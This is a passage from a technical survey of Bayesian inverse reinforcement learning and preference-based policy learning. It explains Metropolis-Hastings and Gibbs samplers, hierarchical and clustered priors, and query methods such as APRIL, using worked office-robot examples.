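|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.136 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.148 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.074 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The speed weight of 0.4 has a final probability of 0.79. Fixing η at 2 would have given 0.98, and fixing it at 0.5 would have given 0.65. The prior on η therefore keeps the learner from drawing too strong a conclusion from three trips by someone whose reliability is unknown.

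### Two samplers

A table like this is impossible when every state and action has its own unknown reward, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that in the long run visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. In each round, the sampler draws a new reward function and η from their priors, solves the decision process to find the optimal Q-values, and multiplies together the softmax probabilities of all the demonstrated actions. The product is p̃, the likelihood of the proposal, and p is the same quantity for the current sample.

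The general rule is to accept a proposal x̃ in place of the current x with probability

min{ 1, [f(x̃) / g(x̃)] / [f(x) / g(x)] }

where f is the distribution to sample from and g is the distribution of proposals. Here f is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and g is the prior. The prior cancels, so the acceptance probability is min{1, p̃/p}. If the current sample in the robot example is a speed weight of 0.4 with η = 2, and the proposal is 0.6 with η = 0.5, the sampler accepts with probability 0.074/0.148, or one half. If it rejects the proposal, it counts the current sample again.

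The published pseudocode divides p̃ by the prior once more. Code that follows it will sample from the likelihood alone, as if all reward functions and inverse temperatures were equally probable at the start. An earlier, anonymous draft by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis has the likelihood alone at that line, which agrees with the derivation, but misprints "min" as "max" on the next line.

The second sampler also reconstructs the rewards the demonstrator received. Suppose each action in each state gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the prior on that probability is uniform. The sampler starts with a guessed reward for every step of the demonstration. If the demonstrator took a certain action in the same state three times and the guessed rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the uniform distribution becomes a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2, whose mean is 0.6. The sampler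 then draws a reward function from the updated distributions, accepts or rejects it by the likelihood ratio, and uses the result to generate a new sequence of guessed rewards.

This is a Gibbs sampler with a Metropolis-Hastings step. It alternates between two unknowns, drawing each one given the other. It suits problems where the rewards received are the main interest, but it requires a strong assumption about the distribution those rewards come from.

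### Doing better than the demonstrator

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers in two kinds of random environment. In the first, each of four actions leads to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. The second is a maze in which a move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the agent to a random adjacent square. They averaged the results over 100 environments, each with a simulated demonstrator that followed a softmax policy. They drew 10,000 samples for each environment, with 2,000 steps to let the random walk settle.

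They compared the demonstrator's policy with policies from five algorithms: the two samplers, a version of the 2007 Bayesian method, Ng and Russell's linear program from 2000, and MWAL, a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire that guards against the worst case. Each learned policy always took the best action under the estimated reward function.

The Metropolis-Hastings policy beat the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal, and its lead over the other methods did not depend on the number of states. The Gibbs policy usually fell between the Metropolis-Hastings policy and the demonstrator. MWAL stayed close to the demonstrator but never beat it, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attributed to excessive caution. The linear program and the 2007 method did not improve on the demonstrator on average and were often much worse. Longer demonstrations helped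 the new samplers more than the older methods.

A learner can outdo the person it learns from, as the three trips show. If the true speed weight is 0.4, B is worth 4.8 and A is worth 4.4, so the manager, who took B twice and A once, averaged 4.67. The posterior mean of the speed weight is 0.443, just below the 0.444 at which A and B tie. The learner therefore treats the trip along A as a mistake and takes B every time, earning 4.8.

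But the margin is small. If the manager had made a fourth trip along A, the mean weight would have risen to 0.465. The learner would then have taken A every time and earned 4.4, less than the manager's average of 4.6. The learner would also err if the manager avoided the corridor out of habit, because a softmax model treats a consistent mistake as a preference.

The experiments avoid that problem because the simulated demonstrators made the kind of random errors that the new samplers assume. The true rewards also came from the same family of distributions as the prior. The results therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about how well it works with human demonstrators.

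Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis measure a policy's loss by adding up the gaps between its value and the optimal value from every possible starting state, so a state that the agent never reaches counts as much as one it visits often. The paper's anonymous reviewers objected that this could bias the comparison. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis accepted that another weighting of the states could change the ranking, but replied that on closer inspection the Metropolis-Hastings policies were strictly better than the others. They gave no figures. If those policies are better from every starting state, the weighting does not affect which method ranks first.

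### From demonstrations to answers

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do not address active preference elicitation, in which the learner chooses what to ask. They leave it as a promising direction, arguing that planning good questions first requires a good way of estimating preferences. Each demonstrated action could count as an answer to "What would you do here?", but the learner does not choose the states, which depend on the demonstrator's earlier actions and chance.

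Their posterior needs only one change to work with policy queries. The prior on reward functions stays, and a product over answers replaces the product over demonstrated actions:

P(R | answers) ∝ ξ(R) × Π P(answerᵢ | R, policies shown in query i)

Each factor comes from a response model, such as the logistic one. The model's reliability parameter β can have a gamma prior, as η does, and the Metropolis-Hastings sampler works as before with the likelihood of the answers as p̃. A learner with both kinds of evidence can multiply the two products if the answers and the demonstrated actions are independent given R.

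When a demonstration consists of one choice between two routes, the softmax and logistic formulas are identical. They differ when the expert has a better option than the two in the query. Suppose the manager can also take route C through the carpeted lobby, which scores 9 for speed and 7 for quiet. At an inverse temperature of 1, the manager takes C with a probability of about 0.92 under either speed weight. Ten demonstrations of C would raise the probability of the 0.4 weight only from 0.50 to 0.52. One answer of "B" to a query about A and B would raise it to 0.75.

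Computing the posterior also takes much less computation with answers to preference queries than with demonstrations. The demonstration likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, so the sampler has to solve a decision process for every proposed reward function. The likelihood of an answer depends only on the values of the policies shown in the query. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner can estimate each policy's expected feature totals once and reuse them for every proposal.

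Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, measured the computing time saved on Atari video games, using comparisons of trajectories instead of policies. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) had already proposed using preferences to bring Bayesian methods to such visual tasks. Brown and colleagues first trained a neural network to summarise each game screen in 64 features, then sampled only the weights on those features. With 66 comparisons, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, while the standard Bayesian method took more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw a single sample.

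For each of five Atari games, the learner received 12 mediocre playthroughs, which a simulated expert ranked by their true scores. In all five games, the learned policy scored higher on average than the best of the 12. The posterior over reward functions also helped identify a useless policy. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that did nothing survived for about 100,000 steps and collected a small predicted reward at each one, so its average predicted value was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. But in the worst 5% of sampled reward functions, its value was −1,557 or lower, while the same cutoff for that ordinary policy was 31.5.

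Demonstrations are still better evidence than preferences if they are good enough. In small gridworlds, Brown and colleagues found that the standard Bayesian method did significantly better when it had more than five optimal demonstrations. In that test, the preference method had to generate its own comparisons by ranking the demonstrations above random behaviour. When both methods received ranked but suboptimal demonstrations, the preference method always performed better.

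### Faster and more general inference by 2026

Demonstration-based methods have since found a way to avoid the repeated planning. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, run the calculation backwards. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and derives the rewards from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, whereas computing Q-values from rewards means solving the whole decision process. ValueWalk can also calculate how the posterior changes with each Q-value, and uses these slopes to propose samples far apart but still plausible. In a gridworld with 144 states, it needed 0.77 seconds for each effectively independent sample, while PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran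 and Amir introduced in 2007, needed 246 seconds. ValueWalk also works when the transition probabilities are unknown, but they then no longer cancel, and the sampler has to estimate them together with the Q-values.

ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours on standard control tasks. Variational methods are faster because they fit a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior instead of sampling from it. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, took one to five minutes on the same tasks. But AVRIL makes only one estimate of the Q-values, so it tends to be overconfident about the rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request.

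Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a distribution to the Q-values. In 100 random gridworlds, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL. It is the first Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning to work from raw pixels. In the Atari game Pong it scored 19.7, close to the 20.0 scored by IQ-Learn, a leading method that gives no uncertainty estimates. The method can also query the expert, though for demonstrations rather than preferences. In a simulated lunar landing task, letting it choose the states from which the expert should demonstrate next worked much better than choosing them at random.

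Other work relaxes the assumption that one reward function explains all the data. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis extended their model to several tasks in a 2011 companion paper. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) sorts demonstrations from a mixed group of experts into clusters, each with its own reward function, without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

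Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models, using the likelihood for comparisons. They had a model continue the same prompts before and after it was trained to make its output less toxic. Nobody judged the resulting pairs of texts; they assumed that the trained version's text was better each time and used the logistic model to allow for exceptions. In effect, the data are many samples from a single policy query whose answer is always the same.

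They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. When they trained the original model on the reward estimated after one round, it avoided toxic words by producing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. Estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without this side effect. The posterior narrowed with every round, but a narrower posterior can still be wrong. In a direct comparison, updating in rounds gave a far narrower posterior than a single round, with similar accuracy at predicting which text was better.

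## Learning several related rewards together, 2011

An office delivery robot usually works for several people. If two managers want roughly similar things, learning one's preference for speed or quiet could help the robot learn the other's faster. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ended their single-task paper by proposing to extend the model to a whole population, partly so that psychologists could use it to analyse behavioural experiments. They did so the same year in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011). Like the single-task model, the extended model learns from demonstrations.

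"Several tasks" can mean two things in that work. One expert may pursue different goals at different times, as when the manager wants speed for an urgent parcel and quiet during a board meeting. Or several experts may do the same task but want different things from it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, because each demonstration has its own hidden reward function and all the reward functions come from one distribution. The reasons to expect similarities differ, though. One person's goals can have little in common (the rewards for fetching a parcel and returning it are at opposite ends of the building), but that person is probably about as reliable in pursuing one as the other. Colleagues doing the same job probably agree on much of what matters, and may differ in how reliably they act.

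### What one estimate borrows from the rest

A hierarchical prior is a prior whose own parameters the learner estimates from several tasks or people. Suppose the robot has served many managers and found that their speed weights average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new manager's own data suggest a weight of 0.3, but with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each number by one over its variance:

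(0.6/0.1² + 0.3/0.2²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.2²) = (60 + 7.5) / (100 + 25) = 0.54

The shared estimate stays close to the population mean because the manager's own data are noisy. Across the population, this reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.2 to 0.09.

Sharing makes the estimate worse for a manager whose true weight is 0.3. If the robot repeatedly collected the same amount of data from this manager, its shared estimates would average 0.54 and be off by about 0.24, compared with 0.2 if it ignored everyone else. The error also sends the robot along the wrong route. Routes A and B tie at a speed weight of 0.44, so an estimate of 0.54 leads it to take A, although this manager gets 1.3 more from B. The robot would need more than four times as many observations from this manager, still averaging 0.3, before the shared estimate fell below 0.44. With these numbers, sharing increases the expected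 error for the roughly 1.4% of managers whose weights are more than about 0.245 from the population mean.

Statisticians knew this trade-off well. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) predicted how 18 baseball players would bat for the rest of a season from their first 45 at-bats. They estimated from the data how far to move each player's early average toward the group mean, which came to 79% of the way on a transformed scale. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

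Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter. He batted .400 at first and .346 afterwards. Pulling his estimate towards the group gave .290, slightly further off than his own early average. To address this, Efron and Morris limit how far any estimate can move. A limit of about 0.68 standard deviations gave Clemente .351 and, in theory, keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error. For the manager, the same limit would stop the estimate at 0.436, just on the right side of the tie. But the limit made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who batted .178 early and .316 later. It gave him .218 instead of .244. Early data alone can't show whether a person is unusual or only had an unusual start.

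### Sharing answers between listeners

The earliest work that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf knew of on estimating several people's utilities together did use preference queries. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to tune hearing aids without tiring the patient. Their data came from listening tests that Arehart and colleagues had already run, so the learner had no part in choosing the questions. For each question, a person heard a sound processed with two different settings and said which was better. Fourteen people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing each answered 576 questions.

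The model gives person j a utility for each sound x:

U_j(x) = Σ α_ji κ(x, x_i)

The function κ measures how similar two sounds are, so a person's utility for a new sound depends on how much it resembles the sounds in the test. Each person has their own list of values α_ji, drawn from a normal distribution shared by everyone, whose mean and covariance the learner has to find. A logistic response model connects the utilities to the answers.

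The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm finds the mean and covariance of the shared prior by alternating between two steps. It estimates a posterior for each person using the current prior, then re-estimates the prior from those posteriors. The new mean is essentially the average of the individual means. The new covariance adds the spread of those means to the average uncertainty about each person. Leaving out the uncertainty would make people look too similar, because the individual means have already moved towards the group. The derivation is in a longer version, *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization* (2009).

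To test the shared prior, Birlutiu and colleagues left out one person at a time, learned the prior from the others in the same hearing group, and predicted that person's answers. They compared these predictions with those of a model that started with no information. When the two models disagreed, the one with the shared prior was right more often, especially after only a few answers. The models disagreed less as answers accumulated. Scoring only the disagreements makes the benefit look bigger than it is. If two models disagree on 10% of predictions and the better one is right in 70% of those cases, its overall accuracy is only four percentage points higher.

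Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe their work as generalising the 2009 approach to a dynamic setting, where actions have later consequences. The 2009 approach dealt with sounds, which have none, so each sound's utility could be considered on its own. By contrast, a person steering a robot chooses actions for what they lead to, and the same action can serve quite different rewards.

### A shared prior over rewards and softmax policies

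Their first model keeps the structure of the single-task one, with a softmax policy for each demonstrator, and adds a level above the rewards. Let θ stand for the parameters of the shared prior. For M tasks, each with a demonstration D_m, a reward function R_m and an inverse temperature η_m, the posterior is

P(θ, R₁…R_M, η₁…η_M | D) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(R_m | θ) P(η_m) P(D_m | R_m, η_m)

where the product runs over tasks. The tasks influence one another only through θ. If θ were known, each task would be a separate problem and the other demonstrations would add nothing.

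In the experiments, the shared prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as a manager's weights for speed and quiet. Parameters of 13.8 for speed and 9.2 for quiet reproduce the population above, with a mean speed weight of 13.8/23 = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing both parameters by ten leaves the mean at 0.6 but raises the standard deviation to 0.27. So the proportions of the parameters describe what people want on average, and their sum describes how much people agree. Since the learner estimates both, it can stop pulling the managers' estimated weights together if the managers turn out to have little in common.

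Under a Dirichlet prior, any two entries in the list are negatively correlated, because more of one leaves less for the rest. The prior therefore can't express a pattern such as "people who care about quiet also care about clean carpets". The normal distribution with a full covariance used in the hearing-aid model can.

The simplest way to compute the posterior is importance-weighted sampling. The algorithm draws θ from its prior, then draws a reward function and an inverse temperature for every task. It solves each decision process, computes the probability of the demonstrated actions under the resulting softmax policies, and weights the draw by that probability. The estimate for task m is the weighted average of the reward functions drawn for it.

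Most draws fit the demonstrations badly and get almost no weight. If one draw in ten fits a given task reasonably well, only about one in 100,000 will fit five tasks at once. Fewer reward functions also fit when the demonstrations are longer. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also used a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, as in the single-task paper. In a small test, one long run of this sampler did slightly better than several parallel runs or the weighted draws.

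### A prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is

The softmax formula is a rather specific assumption about how people make mistakes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf thought it more natural to state a belief about how good the demonstrator is, so they built their second model on a policy-optimality prior. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward function if its value is within ε of the best achievable, and the prior is a distribution over ε. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, give its density as e^(−ε), so the demonstrator's policy probably has close to the best achievable value and very rarely falls far below it.

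This reverses the order of inference by estimating the demonstrator's policy before considering rewards. The learner uses the observed actions to form a posterior over policies and draws samples from it. It also draws a finite set of candidate reward functions. It then fills in a loss matrix with a row for each sampled policy and a column for each candidate. Each cell records how far the policy's value falls short of the optimum if that candidate is the true reward function. For any ε, a candidate remains possible for a policy if its loss is at most ε. The learner divides the probability among the possible candidates, then averages over ε and over the sampled policies.

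For the robot, let A and B be the only routes and let the candidates be four equally likely speed weights.

| Sampled policy | Quantity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes B | Loss | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Always takes B | Probability of the weight | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Always takes A | Loss | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes A | Probability of the weight | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

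For the policy that always uses B, only the weights 0.2 and 0.4 qualify when ε is below 1.4, which happens with probability 0.75, and each gets half. With probability 0.21, ε lies between 1.4 and 3.2, and three weights share. With the remaining probability of 0.04, all four share. Adding up the shares gives the second row.

The weights 0.2 and 0.4 are equally likely because B is the best route under both. A softmax model would favour 0.2 because B's lead is larger under that weight, which makes a mistake less likely. Which model is better depends on whether people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

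A drawback of the optimality prior is that a constant reward function has zero loss in every row, so no demonstration can count against it. Ng and Russell's difficulty therefore returns unless the set of candidates excludes constant functions. By contrast, the softmax model predicts random actions under a constant reward, so a demonstrator who behaves consistently makes that reward unlikely.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis also point out that finding every reward function for which a policy is ε-optimal is easy in a finite set but hard in general. Their simplified version estimates a value function instead, and the same parameters determine both the values and the demonstrator's policy. This removes the search and the repeated planning, but it makes the policy a softmax again and drops the prior on ε. They also compared the original 2011 models on blackjack, a gridworld and noughts and crosses,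 and the single-task softmax model did best.

### How many samples are enough

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved a bound for the optimality model. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ and K sampled policies, the expected difference between the estimated value function and the one that exact averaging would give is at most

[1 / (1 − γ)] × (2 + ½√(ln K)) / √K

For γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, the first factor is 20 and the second is 3.52/100, so the bound is 0.70. Values can range from 0 to 20 here, so the guaranteed error is about 3.5% of the range. Halving the bound takes slightly more than four times as many samples, because ln K grows with K, and reducing it to 0.1 takes nearly 600,000 samples.

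The result is stated for the largest error over all states, but the proof applies a standard inequality to one state at a time. Covering 1,000 states would raise the figure of 0.70 to about 0.88, which changes little. It matters more that the bound covers only a finite set of candidate reward functions. The bound applies to the error from sampling policies and does not show that any candidate resembles what the demonstrator wants.

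### Chains and random tasks

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the models with simulated demonstrators. One environment was a chain of states in which one action moves towards the far end and the other returns to the start. In the standard version, the reward is 0.2 at the start, 1 at the far end and 0 in between, so a patient agent keeps moving towards the far end.

The multitask test used a different reward for each task, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A fixed total of 10 demonstrations was spread over 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks. The softmax model's advantage over an imitator, which simply copies the demonstrated behaviour, grew with the number of tasks. Part of that growth may have come from the imitator doing worse, since with ten tasks it had only one demonstration of each to copy. A comparison with the same Bayesian model without the shared prior would have isolated the effect of sharing.

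On a single five-state chain, the optimality model consistently outperformed the imitator, while the softmax model with weighted draws improved only slowly as demonstrations got longer. The optimality model samples policies that already fit the data, so long demonstrations help it. But all the reported gains from adding tasks are for the softmax model.

The other experiment used the random environments from the single-task paper, with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task. The demonstrators followed softmax policies with inverse temperatures from 2 to 8. The single-task model, which treats all the demonstrations as evidence about one common reward function, still found policies that beat the demonstrators'. The hierarchical model did clearly better than the single-task model.

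The hierarchical model's advantage grew as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf added tasks. This is better evidence for sharing than the chain gives, because each task had only 50 steps of its own, so any gain from adding tasks had to come from the other tasks' demonstrations. The common-reward model slowly got worse with the same extra data, much as a robot would serve neither manager well if it averaged the wishes of one who wants speed and one who wants quiet. However, the setting favoured the hierarchical model, since the simulated rewards came from exactly the kind of hierarchy it assumes, which may not be true of real colleagues' rewards.

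### Groups instead of a spectrum

People may fall into distinct groups, which a bell curve around a single mean describes badly. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) independently took up the same problem and sorted unlabeled demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward function. The algorithm starts with random reward weights for each cluster and again alternates two steps. It computes the probability that each demonstration belongs to each cluster, based on the cluster's overall share of demonstrations and how well the cluster's softmax policy predicts the actions. It then adjusts each cluster's reward weights to make its demonstrations more probable, counting each one in proportion to its probability of membership.

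In a five-by-five grid with puddles, one simulated expert walked around the puddles and another walked straight through. The algorithm received 12 unlabelled paths, five from one expert and seven from the other, and separated them correctly. It split paths that could have come from either expert between clusters. The user has to supply the number of clusters, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also notes, but setting it too high did no harm here. With five clusters, the algorithm found the two real policies and three copies. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed number with a mixture model that can add clusters as needed.

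A second test used a simulated motorway. One person drove in four styles, including a safe style that avoided collisions and stayed on the road, and a "nasty" style that hit every car and didn't mind going off the road. Given a new stretch of driving, the learner computed the probability that it belonged to each cluster, averaged the clusters' reward functions weighted by those probabilities, and planned for the average. This worked much better than learning from the new stretch alone, and better than pooling all the driving as if it had one purpose. The four styles were exaggerated, though, and ordinary drivers would be harder to sort into clusters.

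Assuming that managers fall into clusters gives different estimates for the unusual manager than assuming a bell curve. Suppose 10% of managers have a speed weight of 0.3 and the other 90% have 0.633, so the mean is still 0.6 and the standard deviation still 0.1. After the same data as before (an estimate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2), the probability that the manager belongs to the small group is only 0.31, and the average estimate is 0.53, close to the bell curve's 0.54. With four times as much data pointing to 0.3, the bell curve gives 0.45, and the robot still takes the wrong route. Clustering gives 0.31, because the manager now has a 97% probability of belonging to the small group. If the groups are real, clustering corrects the mistake sooner, but it can't help a manager who belongs to none of them.

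### Where answers would enter

Neither of the 2011 multitask models asks anything. Simulated demonstrators supplied the evidence, and the only questions in this early work on sharing were those of the listening tests. In the softmax model, a product over answers replaces the probability of each demonstration, as in the single-task case:

P(θ, R₁…R_M | answers) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(R_m | θ) × Π P(answer_mi | R_m, policies shown)

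The last product runs over the queries i that person m answered. The response model's reliability parameter again replaces the inverse temperatures. This is close to the model of Birlutiu and colleagues, with feature totals such as (8, 2) and (3, 6) in place of sounds. Clustering can likewise compute each person's membership from their answers.

The optimality model needs more care because its data enter through the posterior over the demonstrator's policy, and someone who prefers B to A has not shown how they would act themselves. The answer has to enter later, as a factor on each candidate reward function. That factor requires the difference between the two policies' values, which can be calculated from the loss matrix. The best achievable value is the same for every policy in a column, so subtracting B's loss from A's gives how much more B is worth. In the column for 0.4, A has a loss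 of 0.4 and B has a loss of zero, so B is worth 0.4 more.

A shared prior also changes which questions are worth asking. If speed weights are normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 94% of managers prefer A to B. Asking a new manager which they prefer would then improve the robot's choice by an average of only 0.02 per trip, even if the answer were error-free, compared with 0.22 if the standard deviation were 0.2. A learner that applies a penalty for each question would probably skip this one, and the manager with a speed weight of 0.3 would lose 1.3 on every trip.

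## Experts who rank what the learner does, 2011 to 2014

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, described a learner that, unlike the multitask models of the same year, receives an expert's judgement after each attempt at a task. They had robot swarms in mind, whose behaviour an expert can judge but not demonstrate. Simulators are of limited help with swarms because the computation required grows faster than the number of robots, and because manufacturing differences make cheap robots vary. The robot therefore has to learn from its own runs and the expert's opinion of them.

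### One attempt, one answer

The learning loop has four steps. First, the robot performs a policy. The expert then ranks it against earlier ones or, in the 2012 successor, APRIL, only says whether it beats the best so far. Next, the learner updates its estimate of how much the expert values a policy. Finally, the robot tries out many new policies on its own, scores each with this estimate, and picks one to show the expert next.

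A neural network controls the robot, so its connection weights define the policy. Preferences are hard to predict from these weights, because a tiny change in one of them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and change the rest of the run. Akrour and colleagues therefore predict preferences from the robot's behaviour. The robot records its sensor readings and motor commands at every time step, and the learner groups similar records into clusters, adding a new cluster whenever a record differs from all the existing ones by more than a set amount. The learner then represents each run as a list u of the fractions of time spent in each cluster, without needing to be told what the clusters mean.

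The estimated value of a run is w · u, with one weight per cluster. The weights come from a ranking version of the support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data:

minimise F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · (better runᵢ − worse runᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each answer adds a constraint that the better run should score at least 1 more than the worse one. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which the weights miss this target, and C sets the penalty for missing it. Keeping w small favours weights that separate the ranked runs by a wide margin.

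Suppose the office robot's records fall into two clusters, "way clear, driving" and "obstacle ahead, turning". One run divides its time between them in fractions (0.7, 0.3), another in fractions (0.2, 0.8), and the manager prefers the first. The difference is (0.5, −0.5), and the smallest weights that give it a score of 1 are 1 and −1, so the preferred run scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A third run also spends time in a new cluster near the lift, with fractions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It scores only 0.2, because the new cluster has a weight of zero until the manager has ranked a run that visits it. The estimated weights alone therefore don't reward exploration, so the 2011 method adds a bonus for runs that visit different clusters from earlier ones.

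In the main test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze where all places far from a wall looked the same to its eight short-range infrared sensors. A simulated expert preferred the run that reached the goal sooner or came closer to it. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations over 41 repetitions. It needed 140 when the search asked the expert about every candidate policy instead of using the estimate. Basing the estimate on the network's connection weights did not reduce the number of questions.

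The expert gave only 39 answers, but the robot did about 2,700 practice runs because it tried out 70 policies, for 2,000 time steps each, between questions. In another test, the closest the experiments came to a swarm, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. Learning from preferences reduced the number of questions in this test about tenfold.

Preferences are less useful when there are few behaviours to try. In a four-by-four grid, a search that only looked for new behaviour found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for the preference method. Akrour and colleagues also proved convergence, though not for tasks like the maze. Their proof covers an artificial problem, a row of N states where the expert prefers whichever run gets farther along. In each round, the chance of generating a policy that gets exactly one state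 farther is at least 1/(eN), or about 1 in 54 for 20 states.

### How APRIL chooses the next attempt

The 2011 exploration bonus rewards any new behaviour, including behaviour the expert is unlikely to want. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues replaced it with an approximation of expected utility of selection, which is the expected value to the expert of whichever option the expert would pick. They start from the version space, the set of weight vectors consistent with every answer so far. A new run x divides this space into the weights under which x beats the best run so far, b, and those under which b stays ahead. Expected utility of selection counts the value of x in the first part and the value of b in the second.

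Averaging over such regions is impractical in many dimensions, so APRIL makes two approximations. It solves the ranking problem once with the extra answer "x is better" and once with "b is better", and uses the solutions, w⁺ and w⁻, as the centres of the two parts. It then treats 1/F as a measure of each part's probability, because a small part leaves little margin and forces the weights to be large. The score of a policy is the average over its runs of

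w⁺ · x / F(w⁺) + w⁻ · b / F(w⁻)

For the office robot's third run, F is 13 if the manager prefers it to the best run and 6.25 otherwise. The inverses, 0.077 and 0.16, give an estimated 32% chance that the manager prefers the new run. The exact chance is one third if every direction of w that fits the first answer is equally likely. The approximation also worked well in an artificial ranking test with 10 to 100 dimensions, though it was less accurate with more dimensions.

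Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two problems, repeating each 101 times with a simulated expert that made no mistakes. In the mountain car problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to get out. The expert preferred the run that reached the top sooner or came closer to it. In the cancer problem, a policy sets drug doses over a year of treatment. The drug shrinks the tumour but is toxic, and the expert preferred the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

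On both problems, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 yes-or-no rankings. The inverse method, Abbeel and Ng's from 2004, needed only seven rounds of computation on the mountain car and two on the cancer problem, but it started with an expert's trajectory. Rankings are therefore a good substitute when nobody can demonstrate the task, but otherwise one good demonstration may well be less trouble. The mountain car test also put the inverse method at a disadvantage, because it had to use automatically generated clusters instead of its usual expert-chosen features. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not match either method during the tests.

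### Short clips and a hidden target policy

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, objected that the 2011 method needs long trajectories. They argued that the expert has to compare what fraction of their time policies spend in each state, and has to know how well those policies can be expected to perform. This overstates the expert's task, since the learner calculates the fractions and the expert only watches the robot. But they were right about length, because a short run would give a poor estimate of those fractions. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, accepted that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, but replied that short clips require someone to know which starting states are worth looking at.

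Wilson and colleagues show the expert two short clips that start in the same state and ask which is more like the behaviour the expert has in mind. They assume that the expert has a target policy θ\*, which the learner cannot see. For a clip ξ, let d(ξ, θ\*) be its expected distance from what the target policy would have done from the same start, adding up the differences in state and action at every step. The response model is a probit:

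P(clip 1 preferred) = Φ( [d(clip 2, θ\*) − d(clip 1, θ\*)] / σ )

A clip can be close to the target policy and still have little value. Suppose the manager's target policy takes the robot around the left side of a desk in three steps, through (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Clip 1 goes around the right side, through (1, −1), (2, −1) and (3, 0). Clip 2 goes left but stops at (1, 1), so the parcel never arrives. Counting only positions, clip 1 is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 away from the target, and clip 2 is 0 + 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 away. With σ = 1, the model gives a 78% probability that the manager prefers clip 2. A better distance function could correct this, but Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that defining one takes a lot of knowledge about the task.

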